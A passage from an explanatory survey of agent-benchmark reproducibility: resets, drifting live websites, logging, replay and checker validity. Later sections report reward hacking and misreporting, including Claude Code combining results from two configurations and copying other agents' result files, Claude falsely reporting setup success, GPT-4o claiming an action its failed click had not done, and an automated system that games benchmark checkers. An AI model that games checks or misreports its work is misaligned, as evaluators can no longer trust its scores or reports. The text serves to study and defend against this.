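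A script's weakness is that it stores instructions rather than their result. In the LibreOffice example, `apt-get install libreoffice` doesn't specify a version, so it installs whichever one the package server currently offers. The same script could build slightly different machines in January and June, and it will fail if the sample spreadsheet disappears from the web. A snapshot doesn't change, but it is harder than a script to inspect or modify.

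Gym-Anything uses both scripts and checkpoints. It can save a checkpoint after each script, and later runs load the checkpoint instead of repeating the work. Many virtual machines can share one checkpoint, with each storing only its own changes, and the researchers ran more than 400 environments at once this way. For comparing models months apart, it would be safest to publish the checkpoints along with the scripts that show how the environment was built, because the checkpoints guarantee that everyone starts from the same state.

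A reliable reset doesn't help if it restores the wrong starting state. Aggarwal and colleagues had Claude write the scripts that prepare this state, but Claude sometimes left a program at its setup wizard or filled it with placeholder data and still reported success. They therefore added a second agent to check the screenshots and logs.

The researchers had a similar problem with generated tasks, whose starting states did not always match their descriptions. To produce tasks in bulk, they had a strong model write and test a few examples for each application, then had a cheaper model use these to write many more. They launched generated tasks for ten applications and used a vision-language model to check whether each starting state matched the task description. It matched for 88.9% of the tasks written from examples and 55.2% of those written without them. For a task that failed the check,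 `reset` would reproduce the same faulty state every time.

CUA-World-Long, a benchmark of long tasks, has only one task per application, so its developers could check every starting state by hand. But they didn't solve every task, so they can't guarantee that all of them are possible.

### Code repositories and their libraries

Version control systems such as Git can easily restore the source files of a code repository. But a program's behaviour also depends on its libraries, its data and the machine it runs on, most of which are outside the repository. If a library has changed since the benchmark's release, the original code may crash or produce different numbers.

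The starting state matters in *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) because its tasks use the code of five published machine-learning papers. Each repository contains the paper's datasets, evaluation scripts and the older methods used for comparison, but not the paper's own method. The agent has to invent a method that beats the older ones. If it fails because two libraries are incompatible, its score doesn't measure its research ability.

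Every run takes place in a container that starts from a common base image with basic libraries. Each task sets up its own virtual environment, a separate collection of Python packages, at the start of the run. The repositories also pin their dependencies to exact library versions. This setup keeps one task's requirements from interfering with another's.

Garikaparthi and colleagues also tested whether the starting state was correct. They put the missing method back into each repository, ran it, and got scores close to those published in the paper. This is a stronger check than comparing files because it shows that the code, data and libraries still work together. It would also be useful for other coding benchmarks with known solutions.

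A container image doesn't include the hardware, so two runs that start from identical files can still differ in how much the agents can do. ResearchGym's tasks, for example, run on a single GPU for up to 24 hours, and an agent with a faster GPU can fit more experiments into that time.

### Websites that nobody can reset

AssistantBench, in the last row of the table, sends agents to the open web. Here `reset` can open a new browser at the right address, but it can't restore earlier prices, search results or page layouts. Websites may also show different content in different countries. According to *TimeWarp (2026)*, many sites also try to block automated visitors and will probably become stricter.

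*DynamicMCPBench* (2026) provides the most direct measurement of how quickly live data changes, though for tools rather than web pages. Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues recorded agents using live services through the Model Context Protocol, then later repeated 246 of the recordings call by call, with no model involved. Of the 938 calls that completed, 33% reproduced the recorded result, 67% worked but returned something different, and 0.4% failed because a service had clearly changed its format or lost data.

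Another 320 calls failed for unknown reasons, possibly temporary network faults. Even if all of these failures were permanent, changed answers would still be far more common than broken services. This makes the problem easy to miss, because the benchmark seems to run normally while its reference answers go out of date.

How often results changed also depended on the subject. Developer tools returned identical results 90% of the time, compared with 19–25% for search-based academic and government sources. An agent tested on live services could therefore lose more marks on questions about research papers than on questions about software, for reasons unrelated to its ability.

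Web tasks go out of date as well. Xue and colleagues checked 650 tasks from Mind2Web, a 2023 collection, and found that 47% were invalid or had outdated reference solutions. Some of these tasks may still have been possible, because a recorded series of clicks can stop working while another route still leads to the goal. In *WebFovea (2026)*, a test of 100 tasks on live sites, 13 reference answers no longer matched the site or used a different definition, and 16 sites were unreachable from the researchers' network. An agent would have lost marks on many of these tasks whatever it did.

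Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EverydayBench*, measured how changes to the web affect scores. Their benchmark has 77 everyday tasks, such as choosing a product or planning a trip, and an automated judge checks the agent's claims against the current versions of the pages the agent cites. They saved a set of answers and had the judge score them again later. The average fell from 68.98% to 63.01% after 20 days and to 61.42% after 30. When the judge rescored another fixed set immediately, the results differed by less than one point, so changes to the web probably explain most of the fall.

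New attempts at the same tasks showed no such decline. When Huang and colleagues ran three agents twice, 30 days apart, the ranking by average score stayed the same. This is probably because the tasks specify criteria for a good answer instead of one correct answer. For example, an agent can recommend any suitable bag that costs less than $75 on the day of the evaluation. Three agents over one month are limited evidence, but this design seems to hold up better than a fixed list of answers.

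Another option is to record the services' responses, much as Shi and colleagues did with web traffic in 2017. For their main results, Kamiński and colleagues give every model the recorded responses instead of access to the live services. Every attempt then starts from the same data, but a request that doesn't closely match a recorded one returns an error. An agent that takes a valid approach missing from the recording therefore fails, so a low score may partly reflect gaps in the recording.

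Other benchmark developers keep using live sites and repair their tasks. *PersonaTrail (2026)* replays recorded clicks on the current site, which costs little because it needs no language model. If fewer than three replays reach the expected page, a capable model receives the correct target and tries to reach it. A task that fails both checks needs repair. This procedure can distinguish a redesigned page from an impossible task. However, a successful replay doesn't prove that the reference answer is still correct, because the information on the page may have changed.

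### What a version number covers

Even before language agents, the version number in a Gym environment's name did not always determine what an agent observed. Ant is a simulated four-legged robot that runs on MuJoCo, a separate physics simulator. In the GitHub bug report *Contact forces are zero in Ant-v2/v3*, users found that with MuJoCo 2.0, the last 84 of the robot's 111 observation values were always zero, when they should have described the forces from contact with the ground. The environment had the same name with older versions of MuJoCo, so two papers could both report results on `Ant-v2` even though their agents had received different information.

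The Farama Foundation now lists which simulator each version of the MuJoCo environments needs and keeps some old versions available for reproducing earlier results. But `v5` requires MuJoCo 2.3.3 or any later release, so the environment's version number doesn't identify the exact simulator release.

A web agent's environment depends on a lot of outside software, including a browser, an automation library, an operating system and often a server. Freezing all of it would block security updates and bug fixes. AgentLab instead records the benchmark version, package versions, operating system, exact code revision and time of each study. These records help researchers work out why two scores differ, though they don't prevent the software from changing.

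For a benchmark on live websites, a version number can specify the instructions and the checker, but not the state of the sites. Without regular maintenance, the version number may not even specify the instructions. WebVoyager is a widely used benchmark on 15 live websites, but its creators haven't actively maintained it, according to *Emergence WebVoyager (2026)*, so other developers made their own changes. Browser Use excluded 55 tasks as impossible, although many were only difficult. Skyvern changed a request for a five-star cookie recipe to one with at least 4.5 stars, which is much easier to find. Both reported their results under the name WebVoyager. *Emergence WebVoyager* recommends officially removing impossible tasks and recalculating all earlier scores, which is practical only if developers publish their results for each task.

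*The Hard Part Comes After Search (2026)* has a stricter policy for its benchmark, KNOWS. Its developers promise to regularly check by hand 23 web addresses and 20 tasks with reference data from websites. They will release any change as a new version and archive the old one, so that earlier results remain interpretable and reproducible. Old scores should remain interpretable because anyone can look up the tasks and checking scripts behind them, but they won't be fully reproducible, since a new model would have to attempt the old tasks on the current websites.

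## What is logged, and what a replay can show

Once a website or a model has changed, nobody can repeat an old run exactly, and the log becomes the main evidence of what the agent did. The Monitor that Brockman and colleagues built into Gym tracked every step and reset and could record videos. Its records were enough to plot learning curves, and a video of a CartPole run shows nearly everything that happened.

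A language agent needs a fuller record, because even a complete list of actions and observations can leave out the cause of a mistake. When GPT-4o ordered one laptop instead of six, its click on the quantity menu had failed, but it stated that the quantity was now 6, and the scaffold repeated that statement in every later context. A list of actions and observations would have included the failed click but not the false statement. Such a list can also omit changes to the environment, because a shell command can change files or start programs that no observation mentions.

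### Three meanings of "state"

The environment state is everything about the environment that determines what happens next. The context is the text and images in one model call. The scaffold's memory is whatever the scaffold keeps between calls, such as notes or the full message history. The next context may include all or none of it.

Software documentation uses "state" for any of these. In OpenEnv, `State` means the environment's internal state. In Inspect, an evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), "agent state" means things like the message history (UK AISI, *Agent Checkpointing*). Inspect also has a `Store`, where tools and other components can share state (UK AISI, *inspect_ai.util*).

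When an agent's context grows too long, many scaffolds compact it by replacing older messages with a summary. This changes the context without advancing the environment, so *FOCUS* (2026), a paper on training agents for long tasks, uses one symbol for the context and another for the task, its files and the progress of the run.

An agent's context can contradict the state of its sandbox and scaffold. Harbor, an evaluation framework, can start an agent with the conversation from an earlier run. Harbor's *Loading trajectories* warns that this does not restore the files in the sandbox, the isolated system in which the agent works. Suppose the earlier agent created `hello.txt`, received the message "File created successfully", and marked the task complete on a to-do list that its scaffold kept separately. After loading, the context still contains the success message, but the new sandbox has no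 such file and the new scaffold's to-do list is empty. If the model relies on its context, it will move on to the next task and fail later for no obvious reason.

Some designs keep the agent's memory inside the environment. In *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026), the agent saves notes as files in a workspace folder called `.agent_memory/`. The notes survive when a new context replaces the old one, but the new context doesn't include their contents, so the agent has to open the files. A single shell command can change both a note and the task's source code. A log that labelled each command as either "task" or "memory" would therefore mislabel some commands.

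### The trajectory as a formal object

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, divide a run into K steps. At step k, the model receives a context Cₖ and generates a response Gₖ, and the environment answers with Rₖ. If the scaffold only ever adds to the conversation, then Cₖ₊₁ = Cₖ ⊕ Gₖ ⊕ Rₖ, where ⊕ means joining texts end to end. Everything after the first context follows from the responses, so the whole trajectory fits in one sequence:

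τ = C₁ ⊕ G₁ ⊕ R₁ ⊕ G₂ ⊕ R₂ ⊕ … ⊕ G_K ⊕ R_K

Bjarnason and colleagues restrict this definition to scaffolds that never shorten or summarise the conversation. AgentLab's default agent, which kept all its past reasoning but only the latest error, doesn't qualify. For such scaffolds, the log has to store each context separately:

τ = ((C₁, G₁, R₁), (C₂, G₂, R₂), …, (C_K, G_K, R_K))

*Agent-R1* (2025), a framework for training agents, stores the full history of steps and builds each new context from it with a rule, which may omit or summarise parts. If the rule is ordinary code, a researcher with the history and the right version of the code can rebuild every context. If a model writes the summaries, the log must include them, because a second call could produce a different summary. *MemGym* (2026), a test of agents' memory, saves the context that the model received at every step, so researchers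 don't need to rebuild it.

Storing every context takes a lot of space, since each one repeats most of the previous one. If every step adds n tokens, the contexts of K steps add up to n(1 + 2 + … + K) = nK(K + 1)/2 tokens. An agent that adds 1,000 tokens at each of 100 steps produces about 5 million tokens of context from 100,000 tokens of new text. UK AISI's *Log Files* describes how Inspect saves space by storing a repeated message only once. This and better compression made the logs of typical agent benchmarks about ten times smaller.

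A sequence of separate contexts is too simple to represent a run in which an agent delegates work. *QwenGyre* (2026) describes one run in which Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, built a Python library from a written specification over 636 model requests. The main agent called sub-agents five times, each with its own conversation, and some conversations were compacted or restarted, so the episode produced ten candidate trajectories. Joining the conversations into one transcript would be wrong because some replies would then follow messages that were not in the model's input when it wrote those replies. A log of such a run needs a separate trajectory for each conversation and a link from each sub-agent to the call that started it.

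### What a useful log contains

The trajectory is the core of a log, but it leaves out much of what a reader needs to explain a score.

| What to record | What a reader can find out from it |
|---|---|
| versions of the model, scaffold, benchmark and software packages | whether two runs tested the same system |
| the full prompt for each model call, with tool descriptions and settings | what information the model had |
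| the model's complete reply, next to the action that the scaffold extracted | whether a bad action came from the model or the parser |
| observations, before and after the scaffold shortened them | whether the scaffold removed something important |
| changes to the environment state and the scaffold's memory | what happened without appearing in any observation |
| tokens, cost and time | how close the agent came to a limit |
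| errors, retries and the reason the episode ended | whether the agent or the infrastructure failed |

The reply and the action belong side by side in the log so that readers can spot parsing errors, such as when the parser read the 0 in "0.031" as a move to the left.

Inspect covers most of this list. It logs every evaluation and divides each episode into typed events, which UK AISI's *inspect_ai.event* documents. A model event contains the input messages, available tools, settings and output. Other events record tool calls, commands in the sandbox, changes to the `Store`, errors, scores, and the type of limit that stopped an episode. If someone corrects a score, Inspect's editing function keeps the original value and can record who changed it and why.

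Inspect's default settings still leave gaps. It cuts the recorded output of a sandbox command to 100 lines. Unless the tester asks for all raw requests to the model's provider, it saves them only for the first few calls and for calls that fail. These are usually enough to check that requests are formatted correctly, but a tester who expects a dispute about a particular call should turn on full logging beforehand.

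Harbor's format is designed for moving trajectories between tools. Harbor's *Agent Trajectory Format (ATIF)* describes a JSON file that begins with the names and versions of the agent and model, followed by numbered steps, each with its message, reasoning, tool calls, observations, token counts and cost. Harbor can produce such files for Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and several other agents. Converting a file for another agent may drop system messages, images and details specific to the original agent, so it's safer to keep the original session file as well. The format is also changing. Harbor's page describes version 1.4, while *atif*, an independent Python package, already implements version 1.8. The trajectory file is only part of Harbor's output. Transluce, whose Docent software imports these results, lists separate folders for the agent and the checker, plus configuration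 and result files.

Changes to the environment state are the hardest item to record. *Crab* (Wu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) found that about 60% of the tool calls in its command-line tasks were shell commands. A command such as `python arbitrary_script.py` may edit files, start a program that keeps running, or just print a number, and the log entry looks the same in each case. Only 5.3% of 12,483 commands contained the symbol that redirects output, for example into a file. *Crab* therefore monitors the operating system after each turn. More than 75% of turns left no change that mattered for recovering the run, so a log of state changes could be much shorter than a log of commands.

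OpenEnv's `state` command is a more modest solution that lets a researcher query the environment without advancing it. By default, it returns an episode identifier and the number of steps so far. The environment's developer can add other data, such as the secret word in a word game. In a coding environment, the command doesn't return the files unless someone writes code to include them, so a call to `state` is not a snapshot. The agent shouldn't have access to this information, and Hugging Face's documentation describes two precautions. None of the agent's tools may be named `state`, and a server in production mode doesn't offer the ordinary web addresses for `reset`, `step` and `state`.

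OpenEnv's web interface also keeps an action log with the time, action, observation, reward, `done` flag and step count. The log can't include the model's context, because the model runs in a separate program and the environment's server never receives that context.

### Reading an old run

AgentLab groups the runs of one or more agents on a benchmark into a study and saves it to disk with the version records described earlier. If a server stops responding or a provider limits the number of requests, AgentLab can relaunch the failed tasks up to three times. Its trace viewer, AgentXRay, shows the goal, the parts of the observation, the prompt, the action and timing data for one step at a time. A researcher can go through a failed episode to find the first bad decision, or through a successful one to check that the agent didn't game the checker.

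Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues added a reproducibility journal for comparing results over months. Researchers can add a study's scores to this shared table, along with the agent, benchmark and software versions. The BrowserGym leaderboard also shows each original score beside the range of scores from people who repeated the experiment. If repeated scores start to drift, something in the system has probably changed, but the table alone isn't enough to identify what.

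GlyphBench has a replay tool that lines up each observation with the model's reasoning, its action, the reward and any notes in memory. Readers could use it to determine whether the weaker Qwen model's long episodes came from useless moves or from invalid replies. Creus Castanyer and colleagues designed the games so that the same seed and actions reproduce an episode exactly, including its random events. The seed and a short list of actions are therefore enough to recover every environment state, which is impossible for a live website.

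### Replaying recorded actions

AgentLab's ReproducibilityAgent applies the same idea to web tasks, where exact repetition isn't guaranteed. It reruns each task in a finished study by AgentLab's default agent, using the same seed. At every step, it builds a prompt from the new page but submits the old action, even if the page has changed. AgentXRay then highlights the differences between the old and new prompts. Because the actions come from the record, the model's choices can't cause these differences.

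Suppose the original agent clicked on element `a184`, and the site has since added a banner that shifts the identifiers. The first comparison shows the banner. The replayed click then lands on the wrong element, so the second page is also wrong, and after a few steps the two prompts have little in common. The banner causes most of these later differences. Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues therefore recommend looking at the first few steps, which usually show what has changed.

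Prompts can also differ because a new version of the scaffold writes out the same page differently, so the reader has to check the version records before attributing the difference to the website. If all the prompts match but a new run of the agent scores lower, the likely causes are the model, the checker or chance. Matching prompts don't quite prove that the environment is the same, since the default prompt omits the page's HTML and a site's database can change without visible effect.

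### Restoring a state and continuing

To see what the agent would do next, the tester has to restore a saved point and let the model continue from it, because a replay only repeats old actions. Inspect can save such checkpoints during long evaluations, by default after every 500,000 tokens and only between turns. A checkpoint contains the variables that the agent's code has registered, the files in selected folders of the sandbox, and the `Store` with the event history. To resume, Inspect creates a new sandbox, runs the setup script and copies the files back. Running programs, open network connections and anything else held only in the sandbox's memory are lost.

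Wu and colleagues measured how much such losses matter. They selected 50 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench that their agent had solved in a clean run. They made each run crash once at a random point and tried to recover it, either by replaying the rest of the recorded trajectory or by letting a live model continue.

| What the researchers restored | Tasks solved with recorded actions | Tasks solved with a live model |
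|---|---|---|
| the conversation only | 6% | 28% |
| the conversation and the files | 48% | 34% |
| nothing (restart from the beginning) | 100% | 100% |

Restoring the files helped the replay a great deal, but about half the tasks also needed something else, such as a program that had been running. With only the conversation, a live model did better than the replay because it could sometimes repair the broken environment. With the files restored, it did worse. Wu and colleagues explain that the agent may notice something is missing and take corrective steps that disturb the run further. This gap is only seven tasks out of 50, so part of it may be chance.

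A resumed episode is therefore not equivalent to an uninterrupted one, so an evaluation log should mark which episodes were resumed. Restarting avoids the problem, but the median task then took 1.81 times as long with recorded actions and 1.55 times as long with a live model.

For coding tasks in Docker containers, MemGym re-executes the recorded actions up to a chosen step, then hands the container to an agent that continues with live model calls. This lets researchers compare ways of managing memory from the same point in the same repository, without differences from the earlier steps. MemGym leaves out runs that never grew long enough to need compaction. The replay depends on the old commands having the same effects the second time, which a command that downloads the latest version of a library might not.

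Sometimes only the scorer needs to run again, for instance after it has crashed. Hawk, a tool from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, can keep an agent's finished work and repeat the scoring. The tester may change the scorer or the limits before rescoring, but not the agent, since the saved work came from the original agent.

### Running the agent again

A fresh run starts with a new reset and uses new model replies throughout. It is the only way to test whether a score can be reproduced. But if a single fresh run differs from the original, that is poor evidence that the environment or the model has changed, because runs of an unchanged agent often diverge within the first few percent of their tokens.

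It may also be impossible to run the same agent. Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues note that a company may update a commercial model without changing its version name. Inspect's logs usually include the provider's identifier for each request, which helps the provider investigate that request but doesn't give anyone access to the earlier model. Researchers can still replay the old model's actions and read its reasoning, but they can't give it a corrected prompt to test whether the original wording caused a mistake. With an open-weight model, they can keep a copy of the weights and run that test years later.

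Effects outside the sandbox, such as an email or an order on a live site, also cannot be recovered, and replaying the agent's actions may send the email again.

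## How an episode ends and is scored

In a Gym-style evaluation, the checker tests whether the agent did what the user wanted, and the result becomes the reward.

### The reward and the instruction

CartPole defines success solely by the points an agent earns for keeping the pole up. An agent that earns more points is therefore better at CartPole, even if a researcher thinks the reward function is badly chosen.

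A language agent's goal is an instruction in words, such as a request to return a water bottle. A programmer has to turn that instruction into a test, called the checker, which can pass a failed attempt or fail a successful one. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) calls agreement between the checker's verdict and real success "outcome validity". It distinguishes this from "task validity", which means that an agent can succeed if and only if it has the ability the task is supposed to test. An impossible task lacks task validity even if its checker is perfect.

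An agent sometimes fails because the instruction leaves out a detail that the grader checks. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) gives the example of a grader that looks for a file at a path the instruction didn't include. The score then depends on whether the agent guesses the path.

The evidence a checker receives also limits what it can detect. The final state of the environment doesn't show whether the agent asked for permission first. A checker that has only the trajectory may have to rely on the agent's own account. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent can write that it has cancelled a booking without doing so, and that only the database shows whether the booking was cancelled.

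### Checking a message

Every BrowserGym task has a `validate` method, which runs after each action. It can inspect the current page, the chat messages and, if necessary, a database. It returns a reward, a flag that ends the episode, and optionally a reply from a simulated user. Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues illustrate it with a task that asks which year Einstein was born. Slightly rewritten, the method is:

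```python
def validate(self, page, chat_messages):
    last = chat_messages[-1]
    answered = last["role"] == "assistant"
    correct = "1879" in last["message"]
    feedback = "Correct!" if correct else ""
    return correct, answered, feedback
```

The method ends the episode after the agent's first message and gives a reward if "1879" appears anywhere in it. The correct answer passes, but so do "Einstein was not born in 1879" and a list of every year in the nineteenth century. An agent whose first message is just "Let me look that up" fails, because the episode ends before it can answer.

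This is only sample code, but Zhu and colleagues found similar problems in WebArena. Its substring matching ignored irrelevant additions to an answer, and its model judge accepted an empty reply when the reference answer was "N/A". They estimate that such flaws inflated agents' performance by 1.4–5.2%.

### Comparing the final state

For tasks that change something, a checker can ignore most of what the agent says and look at the result. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, did this for customer service. The agent talks to a simulated customer, looks up company policy and uses tools to change a database of orders or flights. When the customer ends the conversation, the checker computes

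r = r_action × r_output

Both factors are 0 or 1. r_action is 1 if the final database is identical to the expected one, and r_output is 1 if the agent's messages contain all the required information. In one task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and find out how much money two options would save. To pass, the agent must process the return, make no other change to the database, and include "54.04" and "41.64" in its messages.

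This method works only if each task has a single correct outcome. Yao and colleagues therefore ran every retail task more than 40 times with a GPT-4 Turbo agent, examined the tasks with low success rates and rewrote ambiguous instructions. The method allows any wording and any number of harmless lookups, but it can miss policy violations along the way. As Yao and colleagues acknowledge, an agent that returns the bottle without asking the customer to confirm breaks the rules and still receives full marks.

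A more serious problem came from requests that policy forbids, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse and leave the database unchanged, but an agent that never responds also leaves it unchanged and passes. Zhu and colleagues found that these requests made up 38% of the airline tasks, so an agent that returned only empty responses scored 38%. The GPT-4o agent in the original paper scored about 35%. Another 2% of airline tasks accepted any message containing certain text from the database, so an agent that sent the customer the entire database would have scored 40%.

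A later version, τ²-bench, still has this weakness. Zhang and colleagues tested the checkers for 146 airline and banking tasks on attempts they already knew to be correct or incorrect. An agent that did nothing passed the database comparison on 24 tasks, and it received full marks on 23 of those because the checker required no information in the messages either. On another 33 tasks, the checker failed the do-nothing agent but passed at least one attempt with a missing step or a slightly wrong value. It caught only 53% of such near misses on average.

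An agent that does nothing is a useful baseline for language agents and is easy to run, while random typing is a poor baseline. If the do-nothing agent scores well above zero, the benchmark's developers should find out why before they test any model.

A state check must also read the environment's actual state. According to *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026), a tool in the clinical benchmark MedAgentBench reports that it has written to a patient's record when it hasn't, and the grader accepts this report as evidence. The record stays unchanged even if the agent did everything right.

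### Running tests on code

Coding benchmarks usually run unit tests, short programs that call the agent's code and compare the results with expected values. The tests check what the code does, not how it is written, and only in the cases they cover.

KernelBench tasks require writing fast GPU code, which the benchmark tests on random inputs. Zhu and colleagues found that the inputs varied in their values but not in their shape or memory layout, so code that worked for only one layout could pass. This inflated the proportion of programs marked correct by about 31 percentage points.

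Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of 138 problems from a widely used set of 500 real software issues. The o3 model had not solved these problems consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138 problems, the tests required particular implementation details and so rejected many working solutions. Because OpenAI selected problems that o3 had trouble with, these percentages don't apply to the whole benchmark.

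OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* later reported another audit, which estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken too.

### Partial credit

Pass-or-fail scoring gives an agent that finished nine of a task's ten parts the same score as one that never started. Partial credit gives them different scores, but someone has to decide how many points each part is worth.

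ResearchGym, the benchmark in which agents try to improve on published machine-learning methods, divides its five tasks into 39 sub-tasks. Garikaparthi and colleagues report how many an agent completes, along with a normalised score:

normalised performance = agent's score / score of the paper's own method

This ratio can make a failure look like a near success. On a continual-learning task, where a model has to learn new categories without forgetting old ones, the best of three GPT-5 runs reached an accuracy of 80.4%. The paper's method reached 88.0%, so the ratio is 0.91. But the older method already in the repository reached 86.8%, a ratio of 0.99, so the agent would have scored higher by submitting that method unchanged. Garikaparthi and colleagues therefore also count how often an agent beats the strongest method it was given, which happened in one of 15 runs.

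Scoring that gives partial credit must also penalise mistakes. Zhang and colleagues found a checker for a genetics task that let an agent list every gene without losing marks for the wrong ones.

### Rubrics and model judges

Some requirements, such as a clear explanation or a sensible line of questioning, are hard to test with code. Developers can write a rubric, which is a list of separate criteria, and have a language model judge the items that code can't.

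Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Claw-Eval*, combine both methods. Their 300 tasks have 2,159 rubric items, about seven per task. Ordinary code checks facts such as file contents and tool arguments, while a model judges qualities such as the reasoning in a report. The evidence consists of the agent's trajectory, logs kept by the services it used, and a snapshot of the environment at the end. The agent can't access the grading materials while it works. The total is

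score = s_safety × (α · s_completion + β · s_robustness), where α + β = 1

The safety score, s_safety, multiplies the rest of the score. It is 0 if the agent breaks any of the 125 rules that apply across 86 of the tasks, which makes the total 0 too. Robustness is the proportion of tools with injected errors that the agent later used successfully.

Suppose α is 0.8 and β is 0.2. An agent that completes 90% of the weighted rubric and recovers from one of two tool failures scores 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82, which is above the pass mark of 0.75. If it also sent a forbidden email, it would score 0. When no errors are injected, as in the main experiments, s_robustness is 1 by definition. An agent that completed nothing and broke no rule would then score 0.2, which would fail but still raise its average score.

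A plain model judge missed 44% of the safety violations and 13% of the robustness failures that the full system detected. These figures leave out anything that both missed. Even so, using code to check for forbidden actions is safer whenever those actions appear in a log.

Model judges can also be inconsistent. MCP-Atlas uses one judge for 500 tool-use tasks, and Zhang and colleagues gave the judge the same answers twice with its randomness setting at zero. Its verdict changed on 72 tasks. It also rejected a correct paraphrase of the reference answer on 47 tasks. Its instructions allow numerical errors up to 5%, but it failed values 4% off on 100 tasks and passed values 6% off on 40.

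Judges might also favour models from their own family. In Claw-Eval's dialogue tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 played the user and judged the conversation, and it also ranked first as an agent. Ye and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1 Pro in both roles. Claude led the two other agents they reran by 2.6 points with Claude as judge, 2.6 with GPT-5.4 and 5.3 with Gemini, so there was no sign of favouritism.

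### How often checkers are wrong

Reading a checker's code or looking at a leaderboard rarely reveals how reliable the checker is. Zhang and colleagues instead gave each checker a set of attempts with known answers. The reference solution should pass, and so should a version with a harmless difference. Doing nothing should fail, as should a solution with one step missing. They also investigated disagreements by hand, since a supposedly broken solution sometimes turned out to be correct. Besides τ²-bench and MCP-Atlas, they audited four benchmarks whose checkers are programs:

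| Benchmark | Tasks tested | Tasks with confirmed defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam (professional work) | 82 | 27 accept a wrong solution or reject a correct one |
| DeepSWE (programming) | 106 | 36 give full marks to an incomplete solution |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command line) | 33 | 6 accept a defective result |
| TB-Science 0.1 (scientific computing) | 39 | 3 accept a defective result |

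The numbers for the last two benchmarks may be lower partly because the researchers used a weaker test. They introduced generic errors into correct results without first studying the checkers. In Agents' Last Exam, one checker for a data-processing task compared five totals but never checked which customer each transaction belonged to, so it gave full marks to a solution that assigned every transaction to "unknown customer".

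These audits mostly found checkers that were too lenient. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, looked for the opposite error. They had two models and two groups of people review 150 recorded failures from five web and desktop benchmarks, and found that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong (95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%). In 16 cases, the agent had succeeded but the checker rejected its work. In the other seven, the task was impossible, such as reporting the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery.

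The type of error depended on the benchmark. WebArena's checkers rejected acceptable work in five of 23 cases, including a correct list of five book recommendations. AssistantBench had five broken tasks out of 23, mainly because search engines failed or blocked the agent. The reviewers found no wrong verdicts among 24 failures on WorkArena, whose checker reads specific fields in a company database. Dong and colleagues examined only failures, so they did not measure false passes.

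False failures matter more as agents improve. If a checker rejects every solution on 5% of tasks, those tasks make up 10% of the failures for an agent that fails half the benchmark, but 50% for an agent that fails only a tenth of it. The remaining difference between two strong agents may depend mostly on the checker.

Finding these errors takes expert time. For *FrontierPhysics* (2026), the people who wrote the tasks read the trajectories and output files of failed runs, and reviewers then checked their reports. They found that nine of 168 runs had been wrongly scored as failures.

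Veritas has a model write the checker, which takes less human work. On τ²-bench, its checkers agreed fairly well with the official ones, but on Terminal-Bench they accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. Generated checkers were mostly too strict, while the official ones were mostly too lenient.

### Gaming the checker

An agent can pass a weak checker by accident or by exploiting the weakness. *OWE-Bench* (2026) defines reward hacking as pursuing the measured score without doing the intended engineering work. Examples include tampering with the evaluation, finding hidden answers and exploiting gaps between the task and its checks.

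Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, built an automated system that looks for ways to score on a benchmark without solving its tasks. It achieved near-perfect scores on nine of ten popular agent benchmarks without solving a single task. These scores measure how vulnerable the benchmarks are, not how often agents on their leaderboards cheated. The system found 219 flaws of eight kinds, including running the checker where the agent can alter it and leaving the answers where the agent can access them. On four benchmarks without fatal design flaws, repeated rounds of attack and repair reduced the share of vulnerable tasks from nearly 100% to under 10%.

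The best protection against gaming is to keep the agent away from the scoring. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), the research agent cannot access the final test data. A separate agent computes the score with standard code, and another checks the trajectory for signs of gaming.

ResearchGym can't separate them completely, because its agents need to run the grading script to measure their progress. Garikaparthi and colleagues therefore have a GPT-5 agent inspect each run afterwards. It first reads the task and the grading code to learn what counts as legitimate success. It then looks for evidence that the experiments really ran, such as training logs and saved models of a plausible size, and traces every reported number to a file. It compares the grading scripts with the originals and searches for results typed directly into the code. Finally, it reads the transcript for signs of intent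 and returns one of three verdicts: pass, suspicious or needs review.

Scores alone aren't enough to show that a result is valid. On an image-text matching task, for example, Claude Code tested two configurations. One found the right text for an image 79.0% of the time but the right image for a text only 0.1% of the time, and the other had nearly the opposite results. Claude Code reported the two good numbers as the performance of a single method. Both came from real experiments, but the researchers invalidated the result because no single configuration achieved both. In an early trial run, Claude Code also copied result files left by other agents, which the researchers later prevented by isolating the workspaces.

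The inspector passed 13 of 40 real runs, marked 11 as suspicious and marked 16 as needing review, at an average cost of about $0.59 per inspection. People who checked the suspicious runs found cheating in all of them. It is less clear how much cheating the inspector missed. It caught all three planted cases in a small test, but the researchers had used that test to tune its instructions. It also marked none of the seven Claude Code runs as suspicious, so "needs review" probably shouldn't count as a clean result.

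Auditors also need a rule for what counts as an attempt. *OWE-Bench* counts an action only if the agent carried it out and the commands make its purpose clear. The action still counts if the agent later reversed it. The agent doesn't need to have stated its intention, because some models reveal much more of their reasoning than others.

### Limits on steps, tokens, money and time

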